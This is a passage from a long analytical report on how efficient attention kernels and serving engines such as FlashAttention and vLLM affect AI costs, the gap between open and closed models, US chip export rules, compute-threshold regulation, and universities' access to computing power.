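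The most cited rates for training do count computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold per year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were more capable than all earlier models. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

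FlashAttention can contribute to these rates only indirectly, for example by making longer training texts affordable or letting researchers try more ideas on the same GPUs. Its direct effect, which is to make the GPU perform operations faster, comes on top of these rates. If an algorithm needs a sixth of the operations and the GPU performs them twice as fast, training costs a twelfth as much.

Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, however, so this second factor cannot keep growing. The best attention kernels already run at more than 70% of the peak rate, so better use of the arithmetic units could speed up attention by at most about another third. By comparison, a sixfold gain each year would compound to 216-fold over three years. Decode has more room to improve, since it uses less than 1% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity when batches are small.

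The distinction also affects regulation, because some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. Faster kernels make it cheaper to reach that threshold, while better algorithms let a capable model stay below it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations may not cover some capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

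### Spending and rebound

Total spending on AI has risen steeply while the price of a given level of ability has fallen. One reason is that people want the best model, which keeps getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold per year. They explain that if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

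Some of the apparent technical progress comes from higher spending. Among the models that were good value, scores on the science questions improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant. Holding the cost constant made much less difference for mathematics and programming.

When greater efficiency leads people to use more of something, the extra use can offset some or all of the saving, which economists call rebound. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that rebound in AI offsets all of it. The paper compares falling token prices to James Watt's steam engine and asserts that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises. As evidence, it cites estimates that running models took 60 to 70% of AI's electricity in 2024, up from about a third in 2023.

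Those figures are a share of electricity, so they do not show how much total use grew or why. Over the same period, models became more capable and companies built them into more products, so use would probably have grown even at constant prices. How much of the growth came from cheaper tokens is unknown. A better test would be to cut a model's price without changing the model and see how much more people use it. Such cases are rare among proprietary models, because developers usually release a new model at a new price. Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model in their data whose price had changed after release. Open-weight models offer more such cases, because competing hosts change what they charge for the same weights.

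## Whether efficiency spreads capability or concentrates it

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of making models cheaper to train or run. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it. The performance effect raises the performance that a given budget can buy, so the richest developers can afford more than before. An improvement that everyone can use has both effects, so the same free kernel can help a small lab match last year's best models and help the leaders move further ahead.

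### A tenfold fall in cost

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, f_h converts it into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better algorithms raise f_a, but FlashAttention mostly raises f_h, because it lets a GPU do more operations in each rented hour.

Suppose one lab can spend $1 million on a training run and another can spend $100 million. The table shows what their models would have cost at the original prices.

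| | Lab with $1 million | Lab with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 million | $100 million |
| After a tenfold fall in cost | $10 million | $1 billion |
| After another tenfold fall | $100 million | $10 billion |

After two such falls, the small lab can train the model that the large lab could train at the start. But the large lab can by then train something a hundred times more expensive, so the small lab has gained nothing relative to its rival. How long it takes to reach the large lab's old level depends on the two budgets and the speed of progress:

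delay in years = log(ratio of the budgets) / log(annual fall in cost)

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a group with a hundredth of the budget would reach the same capability 2.6 years later. Cheaper chips would shorten the delay.

That assumes constant budgets, but Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing power for leading models rose about threefold per year. If the large lab's budget grows at that rate and the small lab's stays constant, the small lab reaches its rival's starting point after 2.6 years, but by then the delay has grown to more than four years.

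The leaders' advantage matters less for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so more spending can barely improve it. Similarly, a cheap language model may already be good enough for a content filter. But in direct competition, such as trading or a lawsuit, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues add that some abilities appear rather suddenly as models improve, which can give the leaders a temporary monopoly on them.

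### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight releases let anyone with enough hardware run a model they could never have afforded to train, whereas in the simplest version of this argument people can use only the models they train themselves. How widely capability spreads therefore depends heavily on how good those releases are.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the gap at three months and 7 points. The table shows some of the models in the index, with estimates of their training compute. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

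| Model | Weights | Released | Training operations | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
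| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the computation. By the formula above, that eightfold disadvantage should have put it about 14 months behind. If the estimates are roughly right, something other than the general progress of algorithms must have helped.

One explanation is that followers avoid much of the leaders' expense. Korinek and Vipra point out that estimates of training computation usually cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to it. A follower can skip many of the experiments that failed and can train on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have been more efficient than Anthropic, or its models may do better on benchmarks than in use.

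Some evidence supports the last possibility. The forum post *How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compares results on public tests and tests with private questions, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private tests have their own bias, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a host's faulty setup can make a model look worse than it is.

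Later measurements of particular skills also show larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model, and about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. These tests measure different things, so they don't show that the overall gap has widened since May. But an average of four months can include much longer delays on difficult tasks, as Kimi K3's low score on the harder version of Terminal-Bench suggests.

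Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are more impressed by open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), they write that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic built its business on, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. The claim about R1 is hard to take literally, since DeepSeek's service was generating 168 billion tokens a day in February 2025. But they are probably right that open models became useful for much more work in 2026.

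Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will not keep up in every area, and links the gap to their developers' funding. Efficient software can't solve the funding problem. Anyone can download the weights free, so the developer has to pay for training with money from elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give Llama away because it earned its money from advertising. If companies like Meta stop releasing models, free serving engines will have only older models to run.

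### What it takes to serve a model

The case for wide access is strongest in serving. vLLM and SGLang are free, and a company can start selling access to an open-weight model without training one. Epoch AI ran some of its tests of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks, and of GLM-4.7 through Together. The price comparison described earlier covered 44 vendors. Individuals also benefit, though after a longer delay. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the best models from a year or less before.

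The case for concentration starts with batching, which saves the most money for companies with enough traffic to fill a batch. In the earlier example of OPT-13B, an A100 with a full batch generates about 105 million tokens a day, enough for 260,000 answers of 400 tokens. The GPU costs $48 a day whether or not anyone uses it, so a company with a tenth of that traffic would pay about $4.60 per million tokens, compared with $0.46 for a full batch.

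Models that activate only some of their weights for each token need much larger batches. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 specialised networks in most of its layers and sends each token through eight of them, so each network processes on average one token in 32. An H100 needs about 300 tokens per weight matrix to keep its arithmetic units busy. To give every network that many, the service has to process 300 × 32 = 9,600 requests at once. With 5,000 tokens of context each, at 70 KB per token, their caches take up 3.4 TB. The 8-bit weights take up another 0.7 TB, and together they would fill the memory of about 50 H100s.

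At $2 per GPU-hour, 50 GPUs cost about $900,000 a year. A real service would need more GPUs for prefill, spare capacity and the temporary results of each step. DeepSeek's entire service would have cost $32 million a year if every day had cost as much as the one DeepSeek described. Most individuals and small organisations can't afford these sums, but many companies can. A small customer can buy tokens from a host that combines the traffic of thousands of others, and competition between hosts should pass most of the savings on to customers. Large batches therefore concentrate the running of models more than access to them.

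Some advantages keep growing with company size. Suppose a team of kernel engineers costs $3 million a year and reduces GPU costs by 10%. The team pays for itself once the company spends $30 million a year on GPUs, or about 1,700 of them at $2 an hour each. With 100,000 GPUs, the same team would save $175 million a year. Large companies can therefore justify developing private kernels when smaller ones cannot. They can also pool more caches and move idle machines to other work.

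Nobody outside these companies knows how much better their private software is. Private software has limited room to outperform public attention kernels in prefill and training, but more room to improve on public software in decode and in communication between machines. Pilz and colleagues describe a general move towards secrecy. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. FlashAttention and PagedAttention, by contrast, were published, so companies that adopt them do not have to reinvent them.

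### Whether training is the real barrier

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a large model into a high fixed cost for training it, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low variable cost for running it. A company with more customers can spread the fixed costs over more sales. It can also use one model in many industries, which a specialised competitor cannot.

If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak rate and rents for $2 an hour, Epoch AI's figures imply that the GPU time for DeepSeek-V3.2's final training run, which took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, would cost about $6 million. GPT-5's would cost about $90 million and Grok 4's about $700 million. Matching an existing model therefore appears to cost far less than producing a new leading model. All three estimates leave out salaries, data and earlier experiments, so the total for a follower may be several times $6 million.

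At these prices, building a model is a bigger barrier to entry than serving one. A host can start with a cluster that costs a few million dollars a year, while a developer that wants the best model has to spend perhaps a hundred times as much before it has anything to sell. By this reasoning, PagedAttention helps new companies sell existing models more than it helps them build better ones. But it also helps developers build models, because a good serving engine lowers the cost of training with reinforcement learning.

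High fixed costs had not prevented competition by late 2024. Korinek and Vipra count 16 labs that had produced a better model than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all others a year earlier. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the top three models 17 months after its founding. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

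In what economists call Bertrand competition, companies that sell nearly identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the variable cost, which leaves nothing to pay for training. Efficient serving lowers the variable cost, but the price falls with it, so the developer is no closer to recovering its fixed costs. Lower prices spread access in the short run, but companies without wealthy investors or another business may eventually drop out, leaving fewer developers.

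xAI's quick entry also fits both sides of the dispute. It shows that a newcomer could catch up, but only one willing to spend enormous sums. And similar capability does not bring similar revenue. At the end of 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra, 69% of spending on generative AI went to products that used OpenAI's models. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, although customers could download models a few months behind its own for nothing. Many customers evidently pay for the best model, or for the products and support that come with it.

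### Dependence on one chip maker

Competition is weakest further up the supply chain. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate that NVIDIA had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, a figure that excludes non-GPU chips such as Google's TPUs. The fastest public attention kernels strengthen NVIDIA's position, because buyers of other makers' chips may get slower software.

NVIDIA may also capture part of the gain from better software, even when the software is free. If a new kernel doubles the tokens a GPU generates per hour, an hour on that GPU is worth more to whoever rents it. When GPUs are scarce, their owners can raise the rent and NVIDIA can raise its prices, so customers see less of the saving. When supply is plentiful or rival chips are nearly as good, competition should pass the saving on to customers through lower token prices.

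A high market share doesn't by itself prove that NVIDIA can overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a company may win a large share by being more efficient. Still, according to Korinek and Vipra, the US Department of Justice investigated NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai, a startup that helps customers use their GPUs more fully, on antitrust grounds, and was reportedly also concerned about NVIDIA's CUDA software.

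Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips. Pilz and colleagues expect this to give the companies' internal teams lower costs and earlier access. A smaller company without its own chips has to wait for good kernels on AMD's chips, or for AI agents that can write them.

### Chip controls and the rule of November 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Better software weakens these controls because it lets a lab do more with the chips it has. The Chinese company Moonshot's serving system, Mooncake, more than doubled the number of requests its existing GPUs could handle.

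By the delay formula's rough estimate, controls that cut a lab's computing power to a tenth would set it back 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, but only 1.3 years if it improves sixfold. In both cases, the lab remains behind a rival that can run the same software on unrestricted chips.

The US both loosened and tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing exports to China of NVIDIA's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In November, it tightened the rules for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop them from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

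Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new rule, which took effect on November 19. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

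"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A B200 counts for 36,000 units, so the threshold is about 330 B200s.

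A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak rate could train DeepSeek-V3.2, which took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, in just over five months. If better algorithms cut the operations needed to a sixth within a year, the same GPUs could then train an equally good model in less than a month. A limit on hardware therefore allows more capable models every year unless BIS lowers it.

The unit also doesn't account for memory. An H200 counts as the same number of units as an H100 but has faster and larger memory, so a data centre can serve considerably more users with H200s under the same limit.

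Chinese developers nevertheless expect the rule to hurt them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot releases a major model about every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a possible gap of up to nine months between Chinese models and their competitors. If these estimates are right, one of the most efficient developers still depends heavily on the number of chips it can use, which is evidence against the view that efficient software has made chip controls pointless.

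If Chinese labs slow down, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown comes from the chip rule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how American companies are trying at the same time to stop distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. If Chinese labs owed much of their progress to distillation, they could fall behind even with plenty of chips.

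### What a compute threshold can catch

A regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, the level Anthropic now recommends, would cover GPT-4 but miss eight open-weight models that score 15 to 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Those models were released between May 2025 and January 2026 and took 4.0 to 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

Regulators could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but the rule would then apply to many small companies and research groups. If efficiency improves sixfold per year, the threshold would have had to fall to about 6 × 10²² operations by January 2026 to keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10²⁵ in March 2023. A training run of that size costs about $90,000 on rented H100s.

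Defenders of thresholds can reply that thresholds are meant to find whoever is furthest ahead. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to discover most dangerous abilities first, so overseeing a few companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". On this view, a threshold should rise with the leaders' budgets and need not catch older abilities. This works only if the most capable developers also use the most computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, while Grok 4 probably took more and was the best model only briefly.

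Governments could also control the models themselves. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) describes export controls that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 for the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the framework that included these controls, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for model weights. The controls would not have stopped the spread of models whose developers publish the weights.

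Early discovery helps only if people use the time before an ability spreads. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test for dangerous abilities, share what they find with governments and use their stronger models for defence. They also warn that some technologies favour attackers, so a better model may not be enough to protect against a weaker one. In cybersecurity, defenders have about half a year at the current gap between models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

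## What universities contributed and what they can now do

FlashAttention and PagedAttention both came from university groups, which ran their main tests on eight GPUs or fewer. Companies now do much of the work on successors to both methods, often on hardware that few universities own.

### How the two projects began

Four of FlashAttention's five authors were at Stanford, and the fifth was at the University at Buffalo. Dao and colleagues acknowledge grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and two military research offices. The grants had titles such as "Beyond Sparsity" and "Unifying Weak Supervision", so they probably paid for broad research programmes rather than for an attention kernel specifically. The team also had cloud credits and support from about twenty companies.

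The group also built on work from industry. Its code started from NVIDIA's open-source attention kernel, and Young-Jun Ko, who wrote it, explained the kernel to the group. NVIDIA researchers had published online softmax, and Rabe and Staats talked with the group about the memory-saving method they had developed at Google.

The GPT-2 training runs that Dao and colleagues report add up to about 63 days on one machine with eight A100s, or 12,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $24,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Three-quarters of that time went to the slower programs they used for comparison. The whole project certainly cost more, since this total excludes other experiments, failed attempts and salaries.

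vLLM began as an attempt to fix a slow demonstration. On The a16z Show, a podcast by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Woosuk Kwon recalls that his lab at Berkeley put Meta's OPT model online in 2022 so that the public could try it. It worked, but very slowly, and Kwon started a small side project to speed it up.

Seven of the PagedAttention paper's nine authors were at Berkeley, and one of those seven was also at Stanford. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge gifts from eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft and a16z, and from a university in Abu Dhabi. Their engine had about 10,500 lines of code, and they tested it on A100 GPUs rented from Google Cloud.

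Most of these tests replayed an hour of requests. For OPT-175B, which needed eight GPUs, the team replayed only 15 minutes "due to the cost limit". At $2 per GPU-hour, an hour on eight GPUs costs $16, and comparing five systems on two datasets at, say, eight request rates takes 80 such runs, or $1,280. The shorter test is slightly weaker evidence, because a queue that grows slowly may not cause long waits within 15 minutes.

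### From research code to companies

FlashAttention-4 has six authors, all affiliated with companies and three also with universities. The companies are Together AI, Meta, NVIDIA and Colfax Research, and the universities are Princeton and Georgia Tech. Together AI, Meta, xAI and Princeton provided the computing power. The authors acknowledge research awards from Google and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and name no government agency. The code is still free. The university group still works on the project but has moved partly into industry. Tri Dao, who led the first version as a student, now works at both Princeton and Together AI.

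vLLM grew into a much larger project. In May 2025 it joined the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source software, according to vLLM. The release notes that vLLM published for version 0.20.0 in 2026 credit 320 contributors, 123 of them new. Those for *v0.29.0* credit 277, including 91 new ones.

Testing the software now takes far more hardware than inventing it did. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports that vLLM accepted 1,918 changes in June 2026 and ran 13 million minutes of test jobs. That is an average of about 300 jobs running at once, though many of them need only a small part of a GPU. Companies lend much of the hardware, which Luu calls "a donated fleet worth millions of dollars a year". Luu thanks people who helped with the tests, including staff of Amazon, AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Red Hat, but lists nobody under a university.

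Even this did not catch every fault. In May 2026, vLLM 0.20.0 broke OpenAI's gpt-oss when the model ran across several Blackwell GPUs, and it made DeepSeek-V4 much slower on another Blackwell system. The project had to issue two emergency fixes within days, and has since added nightly tests of complete models on NVIDIA and AMD hardware. A university lab could hardly keep the current vLLM working on hundreds of kinds of chips, even though it could write the first version.

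In January 2026, several of vLLM's creators and maintainers founded a company, Inferact. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) reports that investors put in $150 million and valued the company at $800 million. The founding team includes Kwon and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, whose lab developed the original vLLM. According to a16z's *Investing in Inferact*, the firm led the round and had earlier donated to the research. Cooley's *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026) lists the UC Berkeley Chancellor's Fund among the other investors, so the university may get some of the money back if the company succeeds.

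Mo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Inferact Launched*, say they want to make inference cheaper and faster. In the copy of their announcement on StorageNewsletter, they promise that vLLM will stay open and that Inferact's optimisations will "flow back to the community". SiliconANGLE reads the announcement as hinting at a paid service built on vLLM. Such a service would give Inferact some reason to keep its best improvements private. But chip makers and cloud companies that depend on vLLM also contribute to it, and could continue the open version without Inferact.

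*Inference startup Inferact lands $150M to commercialize vLLM* (Temkin, 2026) reports that SGLang, the other engine in most of the comparisons above, also became a company, RadixArk, valued at $400 million according to unnamed sources. Lianmin Zheng, the first author of the SGLang paper, had also worked on PagedAttention.

### Whether it could happen again

A small budget was enough for FlashAttention because attention is the same operation in a small model as in a large one. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, which is about 1/500 the size of GPT-3, which was already two years old. Anyone could check that the output was right by comparing it with standard attention. Many developers used the A100, so a kernel that was faster on eight of them was also useful to people who had thousands. PagedAttention had similar advantages, since the memory waste it reduced was easy to measure on a single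 GPU.

Other questions cannot be scaled down this way. A group studying why an ability appears only in very large models needs a very large model.

The two projects are also a biased sample. People remember them because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the small projects from the same years that changed nothing. They show that $24,000 of GPU time can be enough for a major result, but give little evidence of how often that happens.

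HipKittens, the 2025 collection of kernels for AMD's GPUs, is some evidence that such work can be repeated. Its team included AMD staff as well as Daniel Fu and Christopher Ré, who also worked on FlashAttention. HipKittens also suggests that there is still room for improvement on chips that programmers have worked on less. There is also room in new kinds of attention and in the decode phase, and AI agents and easier programming languages reduce the need for rare expertise. On NVIDIA's GPUs, however, ordinary attention kernels are already too close to the hardware's limit for another threefold speedup.

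### How much computing power academics have

Concern that universities are being left behind in AI research predates ChatGPT. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and the top 50 universities increased their share of papers at the major AI conferences, while the share from universities ranked 201st to 500th fell. Companies also collaborated mostly with elite universities. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the change to unequal access to computing power, but top universities also attract more money and staff, which makes the effect of computing power hard to isolate.

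Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). Academic teams without industry partners had become rarer in research that needs a lot of computation, especially on large language models, while more academics built on open models trained by companies. Besiroglu and colleagues worry more about who checks the results than who gets the credit, since fewer independent researchers can examine the most influential models.

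Unlike the previous two studies, *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) asked researchers what hardware they had. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at 3 or less out of 5. Only 10% had access to H100s, two years after NVIDIA announced the chip. The sample is small, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to answer, but the H100 figure is low enough that some bias would not change the overall result much.

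Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what academics could do with the GPUs they had. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, with better settings and more efficient software, four GPUs could do the same training in 18 days. That is 72 GPU-days instead of 192, and would cost about $3,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. A research group willing to wait could therefore use one small machine to train a model that might have seemed to require a cluster.

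Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, but that universities were still the largest source of highly cited research.

### What one GPU or one machine allows

To run an open-weight model, a group mainly needs enough memory for the weights. The table applies this to models mentioned earlier.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware with enough memory |
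|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB in 16 bits | One H100 (80 GB) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 284 GB in 8 bits | Eight H100s (640 GB) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 552 GB in 8 bits | Eight H100s (640 GB) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 671 GB in 8 bits | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 billion | 800 GB in 4 bits | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) |

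Eight H100 GPUs at $2 an hour each cost $384 a day. V4.1-Flash would leave at most 88 GB of their memory free, and a million tokens of its cache take only 0.9 GB. With a plain cache of 4 MB per token, the same space would hold 22,000 tokens.

A research group rarely has enough requests to fill a batch, so buying tokens from a host is usually cheaper than renting a machine. This makes many safety evaluations affordable. At DeepSeek's prices for R1, a thousand runs of the 50-step agent in the earlier example would cost about $280. Leading closed models cost more, and some tests need much longer runs.

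Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers, needs the weights. Researchers record the numbers inside a model as it runs, change some of them and see how the answer changes, and hosts do not normally sell access to those numbers. FlashAttention makes this work slightly harder, because researchers who want to see the attention matrix have to compute it separately, which takes a lot of memory for a long text.

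Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, takes more memory than running it. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself, its gradient and the optimiser's records, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 128 GB, more than one H100 has. Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington avoided most of this memory use in *QLoRA* (2023). They stored the original weights in 4 bits each, left them unchanged and trained only a small set of additional ones. This let them fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on one 48 GB GPU.

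Reinforcement learning costs more. At $2 per GPU-hour, the main stage for CantoneseLLM v2's two models would cost about $3,400 and take nine days on an eight-GPU machine.

Training a small language model from scratch has become cheap. In Dao and colleagues' tests, training GPT-2 small with FlashAttention took 518 GPU-hours, or about $1,000. In 2024, the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same size and similar quality in 90 minutes on eight A100s, for $20. The two runs are not directly comparable, because Karpathy used much less text, and that text was better filtered. He then reproduced the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion weights, in 24 hours on eight H100s, for $672. OpenAI initially withheld that model in 2019 because it feared misuse.

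### What stays out of reach

A machine with eight H100s running all year at 40% of its peak rate does about 10²³ operations and costs $140,000 to rent. By Epoch AI's estimates, the same machine would need 42 years to train DeepSeek-V3.2 and 660 years to train GPT-5. No attention kernel will shorten those times enough to make either training run practical on one such machine.

The newest chips are hard to get even for research that needs only one. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that predicts how fast a kernel will run on a given GPU. The team, from universities in Shanghai, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, checked it against real A100s and H100s, and its average error was 1.2 to 6.5%, depending on the kind of kernel. They had no B200 to measure, so for that chip they compared their predictions with the speeds published in the FlashAttention-4 paper. They describe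 this comparison as only a coarse, preliminary check.

The simulation by Ding and colleagues still plausibly explained why FlashAttention-4 suits the B200. FlashAttention-4's larger tiles let the chip finish the work in 14 rounds instead of the 28 that FlashAttention-3 would need. So simulation can replace some of the missing hardware. But the researchers had to rely on speeds measured by the developers of the kernel they were studying, and could not have noticed a mistake in those measurements.

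Outside researchers can buy answers from closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, but they cannot download the weights or inspect the training data. Cheaper computing power does not change this, because the companies decide who gets access. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers give selected outsiders controlled access to their models, in addition to any public spending on hardware.

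### Whether universities are catching up

In absolute terms, universities can do far more than they could in 2022. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, then two years after DeepSeek-V3.2's release, training an equally good model will take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. The eight-GPU machine could do that in 14 months instead of 42 years. Faster kernels and better serving engines add to these gains, and academics who start from free models can skip most of the training.

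Universities are probably falling further behind the leading companies, because the companies' spending grows faster than most research budgets. A university that takes 14 months to train a model as good as one from 2025 will finish it in about 2029, when hardly anyone will want it for its abilities.

The gap between universities and frontier labs is often unimportant for work on kernels, fine-tuning or the internals of open models, as it was for FlashAttention. It matters for safety testing, because researchers cannot find out whether a new model is dangerous by testing one from two years ago. Recent open-weight models help, as long as companies keep publishing them.

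### What public programmes can add

Governments have tried to narrow the gap with shared hardware. In the United States, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2023, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. That would have been about $430 million a year for the whole country, well below the estimated cost of the GPU time for Grok 4's final training run. NSF started a much smaller pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and other partners, which contributed computing time, data and software. In 2025 it invited proposals for a centre to run the programme long term.

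Britain has concentrated more of its spending in one place. Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 NVIDIA chips whose GPUs are about as fast as H100s. At 40% of its peak rate, it could train DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 23 days and GPT-5 in just under a year. No single project is likely to get the whole machine for that long. It could instead give 681 groups eight GPUs each. Dao and colleagues tested FlashAttention on a machine with the same number of GPUs, but those were much slower.
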